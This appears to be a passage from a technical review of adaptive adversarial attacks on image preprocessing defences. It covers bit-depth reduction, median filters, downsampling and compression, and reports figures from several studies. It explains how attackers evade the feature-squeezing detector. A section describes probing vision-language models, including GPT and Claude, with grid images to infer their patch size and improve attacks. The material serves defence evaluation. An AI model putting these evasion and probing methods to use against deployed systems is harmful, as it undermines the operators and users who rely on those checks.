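- An attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the limit on the perturbation doesn't raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit fails on some images.

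### Reduced bit depth and median filters

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tests the feature-squeezing filters against an attacker who knows them fully. The researchers took 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the model already misclassified, and looked for the smallest perturbation that gave any wrong label.

For reduced bit depth, they ran an L2 attack on the model without rounding, so they did not use gradients through the rounding. They rounded the image after every step and checked whether the model misclassified the result. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest successful perturbation. A second method, based on Gumbel-Softmax, searched only among images that already had the reduced number of levels. The table gives the average L2 norms on MNIST.

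| Bits | Images attacked, first method | L2, first method | L2, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 1.38 | – |
| 4 | 100% | 1.39 | 5.36 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.43 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 99% | 1.69 | 6.38 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.86 | 7.49 |

At 1 bit, every image could still be attacked, but the average perturbation was 2.8 times as long as at 8 bits. At 3 bits or more, it was hardly longer than at 8 bits. A tester who ran only the second method would have overestimated the perturbation length needed at 3 bits by a factor of four.

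On CIFAR-10 at 3 bits, the attack again succeeded on every image, with an average L2 norm of 0.945 instead of 0.214. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that size would change each value by about 4 colour levels instead of 1.

The median filters provided almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed a norm of 0.205 against a 2 × 2 filter, slightly less than the 0.214 needed without one, although the same kind of filter had restored more than 80% of the unadapted Carlini-Wagner L2 images. On MNIST, the attacker needed 1.57 against a 2 × 2 filter and 1.29 against a 3 × 3 filter, compared with 1.38 for no filter. A 5 × 5 filter reduced the required norm to 0.612, probably because it blurs the thin strokes of a digit so badly that the filtered image is already close to a wrong label.

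These were L2 attacks, so the results don't show how many pixels a sparse attacker would have to change to defeat a median filter.

He et al. then attacked the feature-squeezing detector. Every attack caused a misclassification and avoided detection. On MNIST, the perturbations had an average L2 norm of 4.76, 23% more than was needed against 1-bit depth reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the average norm was 0.601. The detector gives higher scores to more suspicious images, and there the attacked images averaged 0.168, compared with 0.225 for ordinary ones.

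The CIFAR-10 result also shows that 0.945 is too high an estimate for 3-bit depth. An image that avoids the detector must normally also fool the model after reduction to 3 bits, yet this harder task produced smaller perturbations. The figures from He and colleagues are therefore upper limits on the perturbation size an attacker needs, and a better search might find smaller perturbations.

### Where fewer colour levels helped

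Chen and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation and measured accuracy instead. They ran gradient attacks through the colour reduction on five datasets, including Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs). The table compares models trained without adversarial examples at the full 256 levels and at a reduced number.

| Dataset | Levels | Limit per value | Clean accuracy, full / reduced | Accuracy under attack, full / reduced |
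|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.3 | 99.2 / 98.8% | 0 / 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.1 | 91.2 / 77.2% | 0 / 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2/255 | 95.0 / 83.7% | 4.2 / 9.1% |
| GTSRB | 8 | 8/255 | 97.4 / 95.1% | 7.8 / 18.3% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 1/255 | 94.5 / 88.1% | 27.5 / 30.8% |

Quantising to two levels helped a great deal on MNIST and somewhat on Fashion-MNIST, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. The gains were small on the three sets of colour photographs. The ImageNet attack took only one step of one colour level, which explains why the undefended model still classified 27.5% of the images correctly.

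Palettes fitted to the training data did little better on photographs. With 300 colours, accuracy under attack was 34.8% on ImageNet and 7.6% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the best palette method raised accuracy under attack to 48.4%.

The pattern fits the earlier explanation that pixel values form well-separated groups in MNIST but not in photographs. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised dataset with such groups, if the palette colours are within ν of the groups' centres and the model itself resists changes of up to ν, then the whole system resists changes of up to 5ν.

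Their verdict on CIFAR-10 may be slightly too harsh. When they retrained the model on images with eight levels, accuracy under attack rose to 28.1% and clean accuracy was 92.3%. But the attack was limited to changes of at most 2/255, and a stronger attack could lower the 28.1%. For a model already trained on adversarial examples, with changes of up to 8/255, reducing the images to eight levels raised accuracy under attack only from 45.5% to 46.8%.

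### Dense attacks become smoother

Downsampling preserves low frequencies, so a dense attacker can restrict the perturbation to them. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) did this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* with the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. For a 299 × 299 image, they kept only the n × n lowest-frequency waves of the perturbation throughout the search. With n = 128, this leaves about 18% of the waves.

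One study tested attacks on the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which all altered the image before passing it to a model trained on adversarial examples. The first used a trained noise remover, the second random resizing and padding, the third shifts, zooms and rotations, and the fourth median smoothing. The attacker computed the perturbation for the trained model alone, without the preprocessing, and with a limit of 16/255 for untargeted attacks. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded much more often than unrestricted ones, and the four preprocessing methods added almost no protection against them.

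Perturbations made from slow waves did better than those made from the same number of fast, medium or randomly chosen waves, so restricting the search to fewer waves did not help by itself. Shrinking the perturbation with bilinear resizing and enlarging it again during the search gave similar results to using slow waves, so an attacker doesn't need the cosine transform.

An image 128 pixels wide can hold the 128 × 128 lowest-frequency waves. A perturbation made only of these should therefore survive good downsampling from 299 to 128 pixels (k = 2.3) nearly unchanged. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as Sharma and colleagues did not shrink whole attacked images that far.

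Restricting the attack to low frequencies also has drawbacks. It didn't improve attacks on undefended models, and at 16/255 people can see the low-frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10, it weakened the attack, because a small image has few low frequencies to choose from. Against a model trained on adversarial examples, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 frequencies to 46.4% with the lowest 16 × 16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4 × 4.

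In the four-pixel model with weights of 4, −2, 1 and −1, an attacker can lower the sum by 0.8 without preprocessing by darkening the pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and brightening the others by 0.1. If the software averages the four pixels and copies the mean back, only the total weight of 2 matters, so the attacker must darken all four pixels by 0.4 to get the same drop. The attack still works, but the largest change to any pixel is four times as big. With the original weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the attacker would darken every pixel even without preprocessing, so 0.1 per pixel is still enough.

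### Sparse attacks form blocks

A sparse attacker in the same mixed-weight model cannot succeed by changing one pixel, because lowering the mean by 0.4 requires a total change of 1.6 and a pixel can change by at most 1. Darkening any two pixels by 0.8 each is enough if both start bright enough.

More generally, suppose each pixel has room to change by h, and the attacker wants to change the averaged pixel by t. The attacker must then change at least k²t/h original pixels. With h = 0.9 and k = 4, a change of 0.9 takes all 16 pixels in the block, while a change of 0.3 takes six. Preserving 100 isolated changes of 0.9 would therefore take 1,600 pixels at k = 4, or 3.2% of a 224 × 224 image. If the attacker also doesn't know where the resizer's grid begins, each block of changed pixels has to be larger.

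The table compares what each kind of attack needs to adapt to the preprocessing. The resizing entries apply to an attacker who wants every pixel in the resized image to keep the intended change. For sparse attacks, these entries give the number of original pixels altered for each altered pixel in the resized image.

| Preprocessing | Dense attack with an L-infinity limit | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|
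| Nearest-neighbour, known grid | Same limit, and only the copied pixels need to change | 1 pixel |
| Plain bilinear, even k | Same limit, on the four pixels read | Up to 4 pixels |
| Area averaging | Same limit, but the whole block moves together | Up to k² pixels |
| Fewer colour levels | Push values across a midpoint | Almost no adaptation |

Nearest-neighbour sampling thus offers no protection against an attacker who knows the grid. Image-scaling attacks exploit the same weakness on a larger scale.

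An informed sparse attacker can also account for the rounding error that seems to have caused many unadapted L0 attacks on ImageNet to fail. The error in each unaltered pixel is fixed once the image is chosen, so the forward pass already includes it while the attacker searches for pixels to change.

### Perturbations between sparse and dense

An attacker can choose a perturbation that falls between a few extreme changes and a faint change everywhere. Shirian and colleagues limited the L1 norm and capped the change to any single value. They tested three attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinary model, and in each of the 18 settings they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

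Caps of 32/255 or less were enough in all 18 settings, and the median attack kept 97% of its success. The median peak fell by 80%, while effective support nearly tripled. The best cap ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, for example, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate from 89% to 85% but increased its effective support more than eightfold. Shirian and colleagues found less regular results for models trained on adversarial examples.

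They didn't test downsampling, but their results suggest that an attacker could spread out a sparse perturbation before the software shrinks the image. Lowering the largest pixel change leaves room to scale the perturbation up to compensate for averaging. An isolated change of 32/255 can be made four times larger to offset averaging at k = 2, but the sixteenfold increase needed at k = 4 would exceed the pixel range. Scaling up the changes would also multiply the L1 norm. Capping the size of each change doesn't make neighbouring changes agree, so it may not make the perturbation any smoother.

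For quantisation, a low cap could even be a drawback, because an attack not adapted to the preprocessing would depend more on chance. At 4 bits, a change of 32 levels always moves the rounded value by at least one step, but a change of 4 levels does so only about 24% of the time.

Duhme and colleagues found the best balance of sparsity and smoothness at exponents between 1.3 and 1.5, averaged over convolutional and transformer models on four datasets, but the best exponent differed between models and between datasets. They also rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the balance depends partly on that choice. An attacker who wants few large changes that still survive downsampling might reasonably start in this range, though the best exponent for survival, which they didn't measure, could be different.

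### Finding out what the preprocessing is

Keeping the preprocessing secret offers limited protection. Sitawarin and colleagues could often identify common preprocessing steps with a few hundred queries, and an attacker can reuse the result on any number of images. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* also considers attackers who see only labels. It found that most existing defences against scaling attacks were ineffective when the attack targeted the resizer, the protective filter and the model together.

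In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to vision-language models, which usually divide an image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. They showed models a grid of coloured cells and asked how many cells it had along each side. When the cell edges lay exactly on the patch borders, each patch contained a single colour, and the model often miscounted. By varying the cell size and seeing where accuracy dropped, they could infer the patch size.

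If the software resizes every image to a fixed width S, the attacker can place the grid on a larger canvas of width L. For a patch width of P, accuracy drops whenever the cell size is a multiple of PL/S. With P = 14, S = 448 and L = 896, it drops at multiples of 28 pixels. The attacker can narrow down the possible values by trying several canvas sizes, and finally compare the model's answers for images already resized to each candidate width.

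The team recovered such settings for open Qwen-VL models and for commercial GPT and Claude models. They report that knowing the settings improves attacks built on one model and used against another, because the attacker can avoid the distortion that resizing and padding would cause. It also lets an attacker make an image that misleads one model but not another with different preprocessing. The method assumes that the software doesn't crop the image, which an attacker can check by placing marks near the edges.

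### Attacks made after the preprocessing

Preprocessing can weaken only the changes made to an image before it runs. Evans, Jandu and colleagues tested attackers who alter an image after compression in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the FGSM attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and to 8.5% on images first compressed as JPEGs.

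Evans and colleagues argue that compression brings the image closer to the decision boundary, so a perturbation of the same size does more damage. The survival condition from the test procedure, r(1 + κ) > q, leads to the same prediction. Preprocessing can't remove a perturbation added after it, so r is about 1. If compression reduces the clean margin to 80% of its original value (q = 0.8), the attack needs to move the model's score only 80% as far.

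The fall from 23.4% to 8.5% also includes any mistakes that compression itself causes, so it probably overstates the amplification. The effect also depended on the kind of compression. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM was almost the same without compression (18.7%) as after a method based on principal components (18.1%). JPEG compression rounds the strengths of waves rather than colour levels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary quantisation or downsampling. The order of operations still matters for these, so a tester should establish whether an attacker can reach the image after the system has shrunk it.

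### What the defender still gains

Colour reduction can still make the attack harder by forcing the attacker to use a larger perturbation. In tests by He and colleagues, the required L2 norm rose 2.8 times on MNIST at 1 bit and up to 4.4 times on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits. Whether this helps the defender depends on how visible the larger perturbation is. He and colleagues call both sets of perturbations small, and the CIFAR-10 change of about 4 levels per value is hard to see. But the MNIST norm of 3.86 corresponds to a typical change of 35 levels per pixel, which a person would probably notice on the plain background of a digit.

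Preprocessing can also force attackers to use patterns that are easier to see. Area averaging pushes dense attacks towards low-frequency waves, which were visible at 16/255, and sparse attacks towards solid blocks. This helps the defender only if people look at the images or a second check searches for such patterns.

Detection is still useful against attackers who haven't adapted, including those who reuse old adversarial images or run software with default settings. The feature-squeezing detector caught most successful unadapted attacks, but none of the adaptive attacks that He and colleagues designed to avoid it. A defender who logs queries may still detect an attacker who has to learn the preprocessing first, since this may take hundreds of unusual test images before the real attack.
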